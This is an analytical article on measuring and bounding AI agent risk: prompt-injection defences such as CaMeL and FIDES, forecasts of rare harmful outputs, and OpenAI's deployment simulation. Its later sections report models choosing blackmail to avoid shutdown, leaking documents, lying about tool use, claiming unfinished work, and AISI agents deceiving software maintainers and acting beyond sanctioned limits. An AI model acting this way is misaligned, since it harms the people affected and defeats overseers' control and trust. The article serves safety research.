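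- The agent may send data through a channel only if everyone who can read the channel may also read the data.

In a formal model, Costa and colleagues show that this kind of label tracking can enforce *explicit secrecy*, meaning that secret data never flows directly to a place an attacker can see. The result does not cover what an attacker can infer from the agent's choice of tools or from timing. Costa and colleagues chose this property over a stronger one because the stronger one would forbid almost any visible action after the agent had read something secret.

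*The LLMbda Calculus* (2026) proves the stronger property of *noninterference*, which means that nothing the attacker observes depends on secret data. One version of the theorem holds even if the attacker chooses all the untrusted inputs. A proof assistant checked the theorems for the interpreter that runs the agents, so the interpreter's correctness doesn't have to be assumed. The main theorem doesn't cover what an attacker could learn from whether a program finishes.

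Dongol considers noninterference too strict for many useful agents. An assistant that shares its owner's free times with anyone who asks would violate noninterference, because it discloses private data by design.

### Results on AgentDojo

Most of these systems are tested on *AgentDojo* (2024), a benchmark with 97 ordinary tasks and 629 security tests in simulated office, travel, banking and Slack environments. Each security test combines a user's task with an injected one.

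*SecureClaw* (2026), which presents a rival defence, reports a run of CaMeL in which none of the 629 attacks succeeded. CaMeL completed 29 of the 97 ordinary tasks, while the rival defence completed 59. By contrast, *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025) describes CaMeL's task performance as comparable to an unprotected agent's. The choice of language model probably explains part of the difference, because CaMeL needs a model that can write a complete plan before seeing any of the data.

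An agent can also have a low attack success rate because it does very little. *MetaPermit* (2026) counts 5,581 attacked runs of CaMeL in which both the attack and the user's task failed. In 4,706 of them, the agent made at most two tool calls and then stopped with a message. These runs are weak evidence of whether the policies work, because the agent may have stopped before reaching the step that the attacker wanted to exploit.

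If none of 629 attacks succeeds, the rule of three gives a 95% upper bound of about 1 in 210 on the attack success rate. This bound applies only to attacks drawn from the same mix as AgentDojo's, which the benchmark's developers call relatively simple.

Costa and colleagues compare FIDES with a basic agent, with and without policy checks. The table gives their results for GPT-4o, averaging the task completion rates of the four environments:

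| Agent | Successful attacks | Ordinary tasks completed |
|---|---|---|
| Basic agent | 152 | 84% |
| Basic agent with policy checks | 0 | 42% |
| FIDES without policy checks | 21 | 61% |
| FIDES with policy checks | 0 | 50% |

The policy checks stopped the attacks but halved the number of tasks the basic agent completed, and hiding untrusted data recovered some of the loss. Many of the failures were unavoidable under the policies. Several banking tasks, for example, ask the agent to read a file and follow the instructions in it, which the policies are designed to prevent. A better model helped with other tasks, raising the share of travel tasks that FIDES completed from 41% to 68%. Both models are now well behind the best available, so current ones might complete more of the tasks that the policies allow.

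The zeros also depend on the definition of a successful attack. AgentDojo's automatic scoring recorded three successful attacks against FIDES with policy checks, which Costa and colleagues removed after inspecting the runs. Across all the agents, the cases they removed included calls that a policy had blocked, harmless actions that the policies allowed, and changes to text that did not alter the agent's actions. A user might still count such a text change as a failure if it falsified a summary they received.

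Protection also requires more computing. *Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025) found that CaMeL used 2.82 times as many input tokens and 2.73 times as many output tokens as an unprotected agent on the median AgentDojo task. Tokens are the pieces of text that providers charge for. In *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (2026), 17 computer-operation tasks cost $5.40 with CaMeL and $11.57 with an additional consistency check.

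In May 2026, Microsoft's *Stop prompt injection from hijacking your agent* (2026) announced the release of FIDES in Agent Framework, the company's toolkit for building agents. Microsoft has also described prototypes for the coding assistant GitHub Copilot CLI. The attack figures above all come from simulations and do not measure how often protected agents fail in customers' use.

### An attacker chooses the operational profile

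Even a reliable failure rate from ordinary use would not predict the rate under attack. In the earlier cases, the share of demands outside the certified region depended mostly on weather, traffic or habit. An attacker who finds a gap in the region can concentrate demands there.

Suppose that the developers of an office agent label its calendar as trusted, although strangers can send invitations that appear in it. Dongol gives such a calendar as an example of a source that nobody should treat as trusted. Requests that read a stranger's invitation are then outside the certified region. With invented figures, the decomposition formula gives:

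| | Ordinary use | Under attack |
|---|---|---|
| Requests outside the certified region | 1 in 100 | 1 in 2 |
| Share of these that end in harm | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 5 |
| Failure rate | 1 in 1,000,000 | 1 in 10 |

In ordinary use, few requests involve an invitation from a stranger, and hardly any of those invitations contain an instruction. The attacker sends every user an invitation containing an instruction, worded so that the model often obeys it. The share of requests outside the region rises 50-fold and the chance of harm in those requests rises 2,000-fold, so the failure rate rises 100,000-fold.

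The agent's record in ordinary use would not reveal this risk. At the ordinary failure rate, the agent has a 74% chance of handling 300,000 requests without a failure, and the rule of three would then put an upper bound of 1 in 100,000 on the rate. The rate under attack is 10,000 times that bound. Even if the attacker targets only one user in a thousand, the average failure rate across all users rises to about 1 in 10,000, a hundred times the ordinary rate.

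If the developers correct the label, these requests fall inside the certified region. The attacker can still send as many invitations as before, but cannot make the agent take an action the policies forbid, as long as the other assumptions hold. A universal claim is therefore more useful against an attacker than against chance, because it holds under every operational profile, including one the attacker chooses.

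A measured success rate gives no such protection. If a filter stops 99% of injected texts and attempts succeed independently, an attacker who tries 100 texts has a 63% chance of getting at least one through. Defences without proofs have also lost much of their measured protection once attackers adapted to them. In a study cited by Dongol, attackers bypassed twelve defences, most of which had reported attack success rates near zero.

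### Auditing the policies

One objection to these systems is that, although the model no longer has to recognise an attack, people have to write policies that anticipate what an attacker might do, and a mistake in a policy defeats the whole design. But people can audit a short policy. FIDES's two basic rules fit in two sentences, and a security team can discuss whether they are right, whereas nobody can read a language model's weights and predict which instructions it will obey.

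The reply is convincing for the text of the policy but less so for the labels. The calendar error above would not appear in either of FIDES's rules. Costa and colleagues marked a data field as untrusted in their tests if any AgentDojo attack used it, so the labels necessarily matched the attacks. A company doesn't know which fields future attackers will use, so it has to work out who can write to each data source and revise its answer whenever a tool changes.

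A short rule can also have flaws that are hard to see. Dongol shows that the rule "The user must approve every outgoing message" fails if the approval covers the next use of the sending tool instead of the exact message, because an injected instruction can make the agent send private data under that approval first. Requiring approval of the exact message closes this gap, although an attacker who can observe timing may still learn something.

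CaMeLoT, a system by Nikolaou and colleagues, automates part of the audit. Before any tool runs, it checks a CaMeL plan against rules about the whole sequence of steps. In one example, a security team's agent may disconnect a computer from the network only after someone has approved it. If a plan could break the rule, the checker returns the offending sequence, and the model can try to repair the plan. The checker does not detect missing rules.

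Operators will probably add exceptions to a strict policy if it makes agents refuse half of their ordinary tasks. Each exception makes the policy longer and gives an attacker another place to look for a mistake.

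## Forecasting how often a language model misbehaves once released

CaMeL and FIDES limit the actions an agent can take, but they guarantee nothing about what its language model writes. Nobody has proved, for any useful range of requests, that a large language model will never mislead a user or help with a crime. Such a proof would need a specification, and nobody can define "misleading" precisely enough for a verifier to check. Language models are also far larger than the networks that verifiers can handle.

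Even without these obstacles, a claim that a model never gives a certain reply would usually be false. A language model builds its reply from tokens, normally choosing each one at random according to probabilities it calculates. Almost every token has a probability above zero, so a harmful reply may be extremely unlikely but is rarely impossible. The general behaviour of a language model therefore has no certified region. In the decomposition formula from the first section, P(outside) is 1, and the whole safety claim depends on an estimated failure rate.

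### Why ordinary tests miss rare replies

If a model gives a dangerous reply once in 10 million, a developer who tests 10,000 replies has a 99.9% chance of never seeing one, but a billion replies to users will include about 100. By the rule of three, 10,000 clean tests support the conclusion that the rate is at most 3 in 10,000, which could still mean up to 300,000 dangerous replies in a billion. People already send language models billions of queries a day.

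Testers can also miss a dangerous reply because the same query can produce different replies. Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, put 313 harmful requests to five small open models. They first generated one reply to each request by choosing the most probable token at every step, then sampled 10,000 random replies to each.

| Model | Requests with a harmful single reply | Requests with at least one harmful reply in 10,000 |
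|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 16.6% | 99.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.6% | 74.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.6% | 63.9% |
| Phi-4 | 1.0% | 27.1% |
| Olmo-3-7B | 0.3% | 17.9% |

Another language model judged which replies were harmful, and its mistakes matter more as the number of replies grows. A judge that wrongly flagged 1 harmless reply in 10,000 would flag about 63% of safe requests at least once in 10,000 replies. The 17.9% for Olmo-3-7B suggests that this judge makes fewer false alarms than that, at least on that model's replies.

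### Extrapolating from the most dangerous queries

The *elicitation probability* of a query is the probability that this particular query, if repeated, produces a given unwanted behaviour. A query can have an elicitation probability of 1 in 10,000 even if every reply the testers saw was harmless. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, use these probabilities to forecast behaviour that no test has yet produced. Their method has four steps:

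1. Sample some queries of the kind expected in use, and estimate the elicitation probability p of each.
2. Convert each p into a score, ψ = −ln(−ln p), which rises as p rises.
3. Take the ten highest scores and fit a straight line, ln(1/n) = aψ + b, where 1/n is the share of queries that score at least ψ.
4. Extend the line to the number of queries expected in use, and convert the score back into a probability.

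If Q(n) is the elicitation probability that one query in n reaches or exceeds, the straight line is equivalent to

−ln Q(n) = c × n^(−k),

where c and k are constants that follow from a and b. Q(n) also serves as the forecast of the highest elicitation probability among n queries. The assumption of a straight line comes from extreme value theory, a branch of statistics, which shows that the largest values in samples from many different distributions follow one of three patterns. Jones and colleagues assume one of these, the Gumbel distribution, and give an informal argument for it.

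In an invented example, a developer tests 1,000 queries. One in 100 has an elicitation probability of at least 1 in a million (10⁻⁶), and one in 1,000 has at least 1 in 10,000 (10⁻⁴). The exponent has shrunk by a third, from 6 to 4, and under the formula it shrinks by another third every time the number of queries grows tenfold:

| Queries | Exponent | Highest elicitation probability |
|---|---|---|
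| 100 | 6 | 1 in 1,000,000 |
| 1,000 | 4 | 1 in 10,000 |
| 10,000 (forecast) | 2.67 | 1 in 460 |
| 100,000 (forecast) | 1.78 | 1 in 60 |

The developer has probably seen no failure, but can expect one of 100,000 queries to produce the behaviour about once in 60 attempts. The forecast depends heavily on a few test queries. If the value at 1,000 queries had been 1 in 30,000 instead of 1 in 10,000, the forecast for 100,000 queries would be about 1 in 310.

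The same line supports two other forecasts. One is the share of queries whose elicitation probability exceeds some threshold, such as 50%. The other is the probability of at least one failure when each of n queries receives one reply, which is 1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)…(1 − pₙ). This probability can be high even if no single query is likely to cause a failure. For example, if each of 100,000 queries has an elicitation probability of 1 in 100,000, the chance of at least one failure is 63%.

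Jones and colleagues tested the method on requests for information about 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. A language model wrote 100,000 queries about each substance, and the team calculated the probability that a Claude model would answer each query with one specific sentence containing the information. They then used 900 queries to forecast the highest such probability among 90,000, and 86% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value.

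Across all the sizes tested, the share was 72%, and the average error was 1.7 powers of ten, or a factor of about 50. If both figures describe the same forecasts, the remaining 28% must have missed by a factor of thousands on average. A simpler method, which fits a bell curve to all the scores instead of a line to the top ten, had an average error of 2.4 powers of ten. Its forecasts were too low in 72% of cases, compared with 34% for the new method. Forecasts that are too low are more dangerous than those that are too high because they give developers false confidence.

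A model can give the same instructions in many different words, so looking for a single sentence can miss them. In a smaller experiment, the team therefore sampled replies from Claude 3.5 Haiku and counted any that contained a key ingredient or step. The method predicted 75% of the cases in which no test query had an elicitation probability above 50% but some later query did.

Jones and colleagues acknowledge that the experiments have limits. The later queries came from the same source as the test queries, whereas real attackers adapt and users find new purposes for a model. Angell and colleagues found that even innocent rewording of a query can change the probability of a harmful reply by several orders of magnitude. The forecasts covered at most a thousand times as many queries as the tests. Jones and colleagues expect the line to extend to billions of queries, but going from 1,000 to a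 billion is a millionfold extension, and the experiments do not show that the line stays straight that far.

### Replaying real conversations with a new model

An AI company with millions of users can draw its test queries from their past conversations, which brings the test much closer to the operational profile. In June 2026, OpenAI published a method of this kind called *deployment simulation*, which Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, describe in detail:

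1. Take a random sample of recent conversations with the current model, remove information that identifies the user, and cut each one off after a user's message.
2. Have the new model write the next reply.
3. Search the replies for new kinds of misbehaviour.
4. Grade the replies for each known kind, and use the resulting rates as forecasts.
5. After release, grade real replies in the same way and compare.

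The study used about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations from four versions of the GPT-5 series, dating from August 2025 to March 2026. It covered 20 categories, from hateful content to lying about tools. These are some of the results for GPT-5.4, in cases per 100,000 replies:

| Category | Previous model (GPT-5.2) | Forecast for GPT-5.4 | Measured after release |
|---|---|---|---|
| Presents made-up facts as true | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
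| Claims to have finished work it has not | 256.0 | 281.2 | 259.1 |
| Lies about what its tools did | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Disallowed sexual content | 88.7 | 92.1 | 110.2 |
| Hate | 17.9 | 25.1 | 39.0 |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |
| Unsafe help with self-harm | 5.1 | 5.5 | 3.7 |

The measured rates in all 20 categories add up to about 1,440 per 100,000 graded replies, so at most about 1.4% of the replies fell into any of them. According to OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026), the median forecast was wrong by a factor of 1.5.

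Forecasts and measured rates had a correlation of 0.91 on a logarithmic scale, over 60 combinations of category and model. This is less impressive than it sounds, because some categories are a hundred times as common as others in every version, and any forecast that reflects this will correlate well. In the published figures for GPT-5.4, the forecasts have a correlation of about 0.88 with the measured rates, while assuming no change from the previous model's rates gives about 0.87.

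Predicting whether a rate will rise or fall is a harder test. Among the categories of disallowed content, 13 measured rates changed by a factor of at least 1.5 from one version to the next. Deployment simulation predicted the direction correctly in 12 cases (92%). OpenAI's usual method, *Challenging Prompts*, which gives each new model a set of real prompts that made earlier models misbehave, was correct in 7 (54%).

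Three of the six misses by Challenging Prompts concerned extremism, where it had found no failures in any version and so predicted no change. Without extremism, the simulation predicted 9 of 10 cases correctly and Challenging Prompts predicted 7. Only four of the 13 cases involved GPT-5.4; the others came from analyses of earlier models whose results were already available.

### The preregistered tests

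For GPT-5.4, the team *preregistered* its forecasts, filing them with three hypotheses and the planned statistical tests before seeing the results. It filed a first set before release. The main results come from a second set, which the team filed after improving the simulation. By then the model had been released, but no one on the team had looked at the measured rates.

The data did not support the first hypothesis, that deployment simulation would be more accurate than assuming the previous model's rates would stay the same. The simulation did better in 11 of the 20 categories but slightly worse on average. If it had no advantage, a result at least this favourable would occur about two-thirds of the time (p = 0.66).

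A few common categories influenced this average most. The simulation was much better at forecasting lies about tools, but this gain was almost exactly offset by a large loss on made-up facts, and calculator hacking made the overall result clearly worse. With only 20 categories, the test could easily have missed a modest advantage. The simulation was closer in eight of the 11 categories whose rates changed by a factor of at least 1.5. Developers most need to know about these changes, but nobody knows before release which categories they will affect.

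The second hypothesis was that the simulation would be more accurate than Challenging Prompts. The simulation was more accurate in six of nine categories (p = 0.047). But the team had corrected an error in the Challenging Prompts estimates after seeing the outcomes, so Williams and colleagues do not treat this result as confirmation.

The third hypothesis was that no new type of misbehaviour would occur in more than about 0.003% of replies. An automated search of about 700,000 conversations after release found no new types, consistent with the hypothesis. A type at the threshold would appear about 20 times in a sample of that size. The calculation assumes that the search detects every new type that appears at least ten times, and the evidence for this is one earlier case that the search detected in retrospect. Even if the assumption holds, a new type just below the threshold could occur almost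 29,000 times in a billion replies.

### The largest miss, and what the rates leave out

That earlier case was *calculator hacking*, first seen in GPT-5.1, in which a model uses its web browser as a calculator while acting as if it had searched for something. The simulation forecast a rate of 1.7 per 100,000 for GPT-5.4, but the measured rate was 35.2, about 21 times as high. The previous model's rate was 11.0, so the simulation had predicted a sharp fall, but the rate tripled. Williams and colleagues write that errors of this size limit how far anyone can rely on the method in its current form. The forecast was too low in 12 of the 20 categories.

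The measured rates also cover only part of ChatGPT's use. The study excluded ChatGPT Enterprise customers, programmers who use OpenAI's models through its API or its coding tool Codex, conversations with file attachments, Temporary Chats, and users who do not let OpenAI use their data to improve its models. The model may misbehave at a different rate in some of these excluded conversations. For example, people might prefer a Temporary Chat for requests they would rather not keep on record.

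Another model, GPT-5 Thinking, graded every reply. If it wrongly flagged 1 harmless reply in 10,000, it would add 10 cases per 100,000, which is more than the measured rate in five of the 20 categories. Comparing forecasts with later measurements cannot reveal grading errors, because both depend on the same grader. If the grader never recognised a behaviour, the forecast and the measured rate would both be zero. For deception, the grader also relies on the model's written reasoning, and Williams and colleagues warn that future models may not reveal their intentions there.

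A model may behave better when it recognises a test, and deployment simulation reduces this problem compared with ordinary tests. When asked to classify conversations, GPT-5.2 labelled 5.4% of real ones and 5.1% of simulated ones as tests, compared with at least 98.9% in each of the traditional test sets.

### Errors from the test environment and from changed users

A forecast can be wrong because the simulated environment differs from the real one, or because users behave differently once the new model is out. Williams and colleagues separated these errors by also replaying GPT-5.4's own conversations with GPT-5.4. The model and the users' messages are then the same as in real use, so any difference between the replayed and real rates, apart from chance, comes from the environment. Comparing this replay with the replay of older GPT-5.2 conversations shows the effect of changes in user behavior.

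Suppose, with invented figures, that the real rate is 30 per 100,000. Replaying the new model's own conversations gives 10, and replaying the older ones gives 8. The environment then accounts for a factor of 3 and the change in users for a factor of 1.25, so the forecast is too low by a factor of 3.75. If the older conversations had given 15, the two errors would partly cancel, and the forecast would be too low by a factor of only 2.

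For GPT-5.4, the environment caused most of the largest errors. With a perfect environment, the worst error would have been a factor of about 2.5 instead of 21. The team suspects the main cause was that it generated the replies with different software from what it uses to serve users, a difference it has since removed. This is encouraging because a company can improve its test software more easily than it can predict its users. But both models ran in much the same product, and a release that gave users new abilities could change their requests far more.

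A single model's misbehavior rates change over time. In the typical category, they varied more from week to week than from one model to the next, although OpenAI's changes to the models' standing instructions may explain some of this. Williams and colleagues think that using only the most recent conversations could reduce the error caused by changes in users.

Agents are harder to simulate because their tools read and change files, websites and other systems. OpenAI cannot let an unreleased model act on live systems to test whether it causes damage. Instead, the team took about 120,000 sessions in which OpenAI employees worked with Codex and had another language model imitate the tools' responses. A third model was then shown pairs of real and simulated sessions and had to pick the real one. It picked the simulated session only 11.6% of the time when the imitating model had no extra information.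 This rose to 49.5%, about the rate expected from guessing, when the imitating model had a copy of the original files, records of past tool responses and read-only access to network services.

Outside researchers do not have OpenAI's conversations, but they can replay public ones. The team tried this with 100,000 conversations from WildChat, a public collection from 2023 and 2024. The forecasts were off by a factor of 2.44 on average, compared with 1.75 with recent private conversations.

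### Estimating probabilities too small to sample

OpenAI puts the limit of its experiments at about 1 in 200,000 messages. A behaviour just below that limit would still occur about 5,000 times in a billion replies. Estimating the rates of rarer behaviours requires methods that don't depend on observing them in a random sample.

Wu and Hilton (2024), in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, tested methods for estimating how often a model's most probable next token would be one particular rare token. They used tiny language models with one, two or four layers, and generated random inputs according to eight fixed recipes, such as strings of English words. To check the estimates, they established the true probabilities, which were between 1 in a billion and 1 in 100,000, by running each model on about 4.3 billion inputs. Each estimation method could run the model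 only 65,536 times.

One group of methods uses importance sampling, as simulations of rare aircraft encounters do. The tester favours inputs that are likely to produce the rare token, and weights each one by its original probability divided by its new probability. Suppose an event has a probability of 1 in a million, and the tester makes all the inputs that cause it 10,000 times as likely. In 10,000 trials, about 100 will show the event, each with a weight of 1/10,000. The estimate is 100 × (1/10,000) / 10,000, or 1 in a million.

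Importance sampling works only if the search finds inputs that produce the event. The other group of methods, *activation extrapolation*, avoids this requirement by using the model's internal values. The best of these methods records the values just before the output for a set of random inputs and splits each record into two parts. It then combines the first part of each record with the second part of every other, which turns 65,536 records into about 4.3 billion artificial ones, and counts how many of these would produce the rare token. The count is accurate only if the two parts vary independently.

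Importance sampling was more accurate than activation extrapolation in these experiments, and both were better than ordinary random sampling. Wu and Hilton still consider activation extrapolation promising because some events are nearly impossible to find by searching. For example, a good cryptographic hash function scrambles its input so thoroughly that nobody can find an input that gives a chosen output, yet the probability of that output is easy to calculate by treating the function as random.

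*Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (Parulekar and Liu, 2026) reports weaknesses in both approaches. For the rarest tokens, importance sampling often found no examples and so estimated zero. Activation extrapolation tended to overestimate, because the two parts of a record are uncorrelated but not fully independent. The paper's own method works in stages, like the search for rare errors in image classifiers, but searches the model's internal values instead of its inputs.

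The staged method was usually more accurate when overestimates and underestimates counted equally. When underestimates counted much more heavily, the older extrapolation method could perform better, because its errors were mostly overestimates. An assessor of catastrophic risks might therefore reasonably prefer the older method.

All these tests concern a single token from a tiny model, while the behaviours people worry about involve whole replies or long series of actions. Angell and colleagues apply importance sampling to whole replies from five open models. They alter a model's internal values so that it refuses less often, sample replies from the altered model, and weight each reply by how much less likely the original model was to give it. With 500 samples, they could estimate probabilities of about 1 in 10,000, for which ordinary sampling needs 10 to 20 times as many samples. The method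 requires access to the model's internals and can miss kinds of harmful reply that the altered model rarely gives.

In *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models*, Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026) use a method that needs only the model's replies, so they could also test the commercial models GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. They use a second language model to turn random numbers into prompts and search in stages for prompts that cause extremely long replies. They needed as few as 200 queries for an estimate. But the prompts are strings of tokens selected by a mathematical formula, not messages that people write. The results depend on which second model supplies the tokens, and Eshra and colleagues state that their probabilities do not estimate how often extremely long replies occur in use.

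Deployment simulation uses realistic conversations but cannot reach very rare events, while most of the other methods reach rarer events under artificial conditions. Williams and colleagues suggest combining the two by replaying more of the conversations that are likely to go wrong, then correcting for the oversampling. Suppose a behaviour occurs once in 10 million replies, and only in a risky 0.1% of conversations. It then occurs in 1 in 10,000 of the risky conversations, so replaying 30,000 of them would produce about three cases, whereas a random sample would need 30 million. To calculate an overall rate, the developer must also know that the behaviour does not occur in the other 99.9% of conversations. Finding no cases in 30,000 replies from those would show only that it occurs in at most 1 in 10,000 of them.

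## What a demonstrated failure shows about frequency

Many of the best-known findings about language models are single demonstrations that a model can do something alarming, without an estimate of how often it will. In June 2025, the AI company Anthropic published a study in which models blackmailed a fictional executive in up to 96% of test runs, but that percentage does not measure how often models blackmail people in actual use.

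### Blackmail in a simulated company

Anthropic tested 16 models from several developers, including OpenAI, Google, Meta and xAI. Each model worked as an agent in a fictional company, where it could read email and act without asking anyone. In the best-known scenario, the emails revealed that an executive was having an affair and planned to shut the model down. The model had little choice except to accept the shutdown or use the affair to prevent it.

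Nolan (2025), in *Leading AI models show up to 96% blackmail rate*, reports that Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash chose blackmail in 96% of runs, GPT-4.1 and Grok 3 Beta in 80%, and DeepSeek-R1 in 79%. Nolan calls 79% the lowest rate, but VentureBeat gives a range of 65% to 96%, so at least one model probably scored lower. In a second scenario, set at a military contractor, all 16 models leaked confidential documents in at least some runs.

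The rates changed a lot with the details of the test. According to VentureBeat, explicit instructions not to endanger people or use private affairs as leverage reduced blackmail from 96% to 37%. The researchers also asked Claude to judge whether the scenario was real. It blackmailed the executive in 55.1% of the runs it classified as real and in 6.5% of those it classified as a test. Claude sorted the runs itself, so its belief about the test may not explain the whole difference. Both of these rates are below 96%, so they must come from a different version of the experiment.

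Anthropic's researchers wrote that they had "forced models into binary choices between failure and harm", and that real deployments usually offer other options. They had not observed this behaviour in real deployments. Aengus Lynch, who worked on the study, told VentureBeat that permission barriers keep most current systems from taking such actions.

### The rate in the scenario and the rate in use

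The study shows that these models attempt blackmail in at least one situation, so their safety training does not prevent it in every situation.

The 96% comes from running one scenario repeatedly, so it is close to what Jones and colleagues call an elicitation probability. However, that scenario is not a sample of ordinary use.

To estimate prevalence, an assessor would also need to know how often agents meet such a situation. Suppose it arises in 1 of 10 million tasks (an invented figure) and the model then resorts to blackmail 96% of the time. That would produce about 1 case of blackmail per 10 million tasks. If the situation arose in 1 of 100,000 tasks, there would be a hundred times as many cases. Switching to a model with a 79% rate would reduce either figure by less than a fifth. The estimate therefore depends far more on the unknown frequency of the situation than on the measured difference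 between the models.

The 96% might not apply to a real company either, because an agent there could appeal to another manager or report the problem. No cases are known, but to turn that into an upper bound on the rate, someone would have to count the tasks that people checked and estimate how many cases the checks would miss.

### From "can" to "does"

An AI system is *scheming* when it covertly and strategically pursues goals that conflict with what people want from it. In *Lessons from a Chimp*, Summerfield, Luettgau and colleagues (2025) argue that researchers studying scheming are often too quick to infer what a model tends to do from what it can do. The team works at the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models.

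They compare this research with attempts in the 1960s and 1970s to teach apes language. One chimpanzee, Washoe, signed "water bird" on first seeing a swan, and researchers treated such moments as evidence of language without estimating how often apt combinations would occur by chance. The psychologist Herb Terrace later recorded every interaction between his chimpanzee, Nim, and its trainers, and found that the trainers had been unconsciously prompting the signs they hoped to see.

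The blackmail scenario raises a similar problem, because its designers closed off the model's other ways of reaching its goal and put it under strong pressure. Summerfield and colleagues accept that the result shows models can behave unethically. They think it reveals little about how often models would do so in practice, since nobody knows whether they would behave the same way in a less contrived scenario.

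They also want experiments to include control conditions. Suppose a model is told to recommend one dessert but learns that another is better, and it sometimes recommends the second. Few people would find this alarming. Yet a model that sometimes finishes its task when ordered to shut down may be reacting to contradictory instructions in the same way. An experiment that tests only the shutdown case cannot distinguish a tendency to resist shutdown from a general difficulty with conflicting instructions.

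A broad definition of failure can also inflate the measured rate. In one chess study, the model o3 tried to rewrite the board in 74% of games, which Summerfield and colleagues accept as evidence of cheating. But the study also counted unexpected moves as hacks, and these may just have been bad moves.

The criticism applies more to how people use the blackmail figures than to the figures themselves, because Anthropic's researchers stated the limits of their design. Nolan describes those limits too, but also states in general terms that most leading models turn to unethical means when under threat, which a reader could easily take as a description of ordinary use.

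### When an existence claim is enough

A demonstrated failure can justify precautions before anyone has measured its frequency. If a human approval step costs $1 per task and reliably prevents a harm that would cost $10 million, it pays for itself when the harm would otherwise occur more than once in 10 million tasks. Demonstrating the failure does not prove that its rate exceeds this threshold, but the threshold is so low that a rough estimate of the rate may be enough to justify the step.

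Summerfield and colleagues object to accepting weaker evidence when the possible consequences are severe, because they think this encourages groupthink and confirmation bias. Their objection is sound when applied to estimating probabilities, but it does not rule out acting on a low probability, as people do when they insure a house against fire.

How often a failure occurs in ordinary use also matters less if an adversary can trigger it repeatedly, as with injected instructions. Someone who can email an agent might stage the whole situation that leads to the failure. This concern is stronger for leaks than for blackmail, because a competitor has an obvious reason to provoke a leak, while few people want to provoke blackmail against themselves.

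An attacker needs a failure that recurs, which is one reason to test whether a demonstrated failure can be repeated. In an example from Summerfield and colleagues, a tennis player who wrongly calls an opponent's serve out once could have made a mistake, and only a pattern of bad calls would suggest cheating.

Past use is also a poor guide if people are about to give agents more freedom. *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, describes the staged experiments as stress tests but argues that policymakers should treat them as early warnings. Agents with broader permissions and longer tasks may meet situations that current agents rarely do, and nobody can measure how often they fail until they are in use.

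Summerfield and colleagues reply that a model merely capable of scheming poses a different order of risk from one that tends to scheme, because people can tell a fully compliant model what to do. Anthropic's results weaken this reassurance for the models it tested, because the model still resorted to blackmail in 37% of runs after researchers had told it not to use personal affairs as leverage.

Knowing only that a model can fail is a poor basis for comparing models or deciding how much to spend on each precaution. Almost any language model will produce some harmful reply if testers try long enough, so a rule that rejected every model with a known failure would reject nearly all of them.

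### Ten runs out of 122

In July 2026, AISI ran a cybersecurity challenge 122 times with seven models, asking agents to solve a hacking task inside a simulated network. AISI's *Incident Report* describes 19 unsanctioned actions on the live internet, in 10 of the runs. In the most serious case, an agent tried to insert malicious code into a public software project and used false identities to deceive its maintainers. One maintainer rejected the code, and AISI found no resulting harm.

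Ten runs out of 122 is 8.2%. If the runs were independent, the 95% confidence interval would be roughly 4% to 15%. But the average combines very different results for different models:

| Model | Runs | Runs with unsanctioned actions | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 43 | 9 | 21% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 35 | 1 | 3% |
| Five other models | 44 | 0 | 0% |
| All models | 122 | 10 | 8% |

Using Mythos 5 for a larger share of the runs would probably have raised the average without any change in the models. The absence of failures in the other five models' 44 runs is also only weak evidence that they are safer than GPT-5.6 Sol. Even if those runs were independent and all five models had the same failure rate, that rate could be as high as 6.6% at 95% confidence.

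The runs were not fully independent. One agent left public messages with instructions for reusing its accounts and other material, and later agents found and used them. The interval therefore understates the true uncertainty.

AISI had deliberately given the agents internet access and switched off the filters that normally block dangerous cyber activity. In some runs, an error in the instructions also made the task seem impossible without going beyond its intended limits. OpenAI says the instructions named the networks the agents could attack and several systems that were off limits, but did not explain how the agents could use the internet. These conditions do not explain all the unsanctioned actions, since agents also took them in some runs where they had what they needed to solve the task properly.

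The 8.2% is therefore a failure rate for one set of tests, not for public use. It is most relevant to other evaluators who run the same models on similar tasks with the same permissions. Most users do not ask an agent to break into a network, and they cannot buy these models in the configurations AISI tested. AISI writes that it "cannot yet say how likely such behaviour is" in other contexts.

Part of the earlier criticism does not apply to this incident. Nobody had written a story about an affair or a threatened shutdown to invite deception, and the agents' actions reached real people. AISI considers it the clearest case it has seen of such behaviour without specific prompting. However, AISI is still unsure when the agents recognised that their actions were real, or whether they believed they were in a fictional test.

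AISI responded without waiting to learn how often the failure occurs in ordinary use. It is adding tighter network controls and live monitoring, and checking past evaluations for similar behaviour that nobody noticed at the time. AISI runs these tests regularly, so knowing that the failure can happen was enough to justify the changes.

### Weighing a clean test against one failure

Most safety tests of language models use a list of prompts and count the harmful replies. In *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, a July 2026 preprint, Kaur of the security company APIsec calculates how much the result of one such test should change an assessor's beliefs. The method compares two possible failure rates using a *likelihood ratio*, which is the probability of the result at the higher rate divided by its probability at the lower one, so a ratio above 1 favours the higher rate.

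Suppose the model fails on either 1 in 1,000 or 1 in 2,000 prompts, and it passes all 520 independent prompts in a test. The probability of this result is 0.999^520, or 59.4%, at the higher failure rate and 0.9995^520, or 77.1%, at the lower. The likelihood ratio of the higher rate to the lower is 0.77.

If exactly one prompt fails, it could be any of the 520. The probability is therefore 520 × p × (1 − p)^519, where p is the failure rate. The 520 cancels when the assessor divides one probability by the other, which leaves

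(0.001 / 0.0005) × (0.999 / 0.9995)^519 ≈ 1.54.

The single failure doubles the likelihood ratio in favor of the higher rate, and the 519 successes reduce it to 1.54. If the assessor initially considers the two rates equally likely, one failure raises the probability of the higher rate from 50% to 61%, and a test with no failures would lower it to 44% instead, so neither result is strong evidence.

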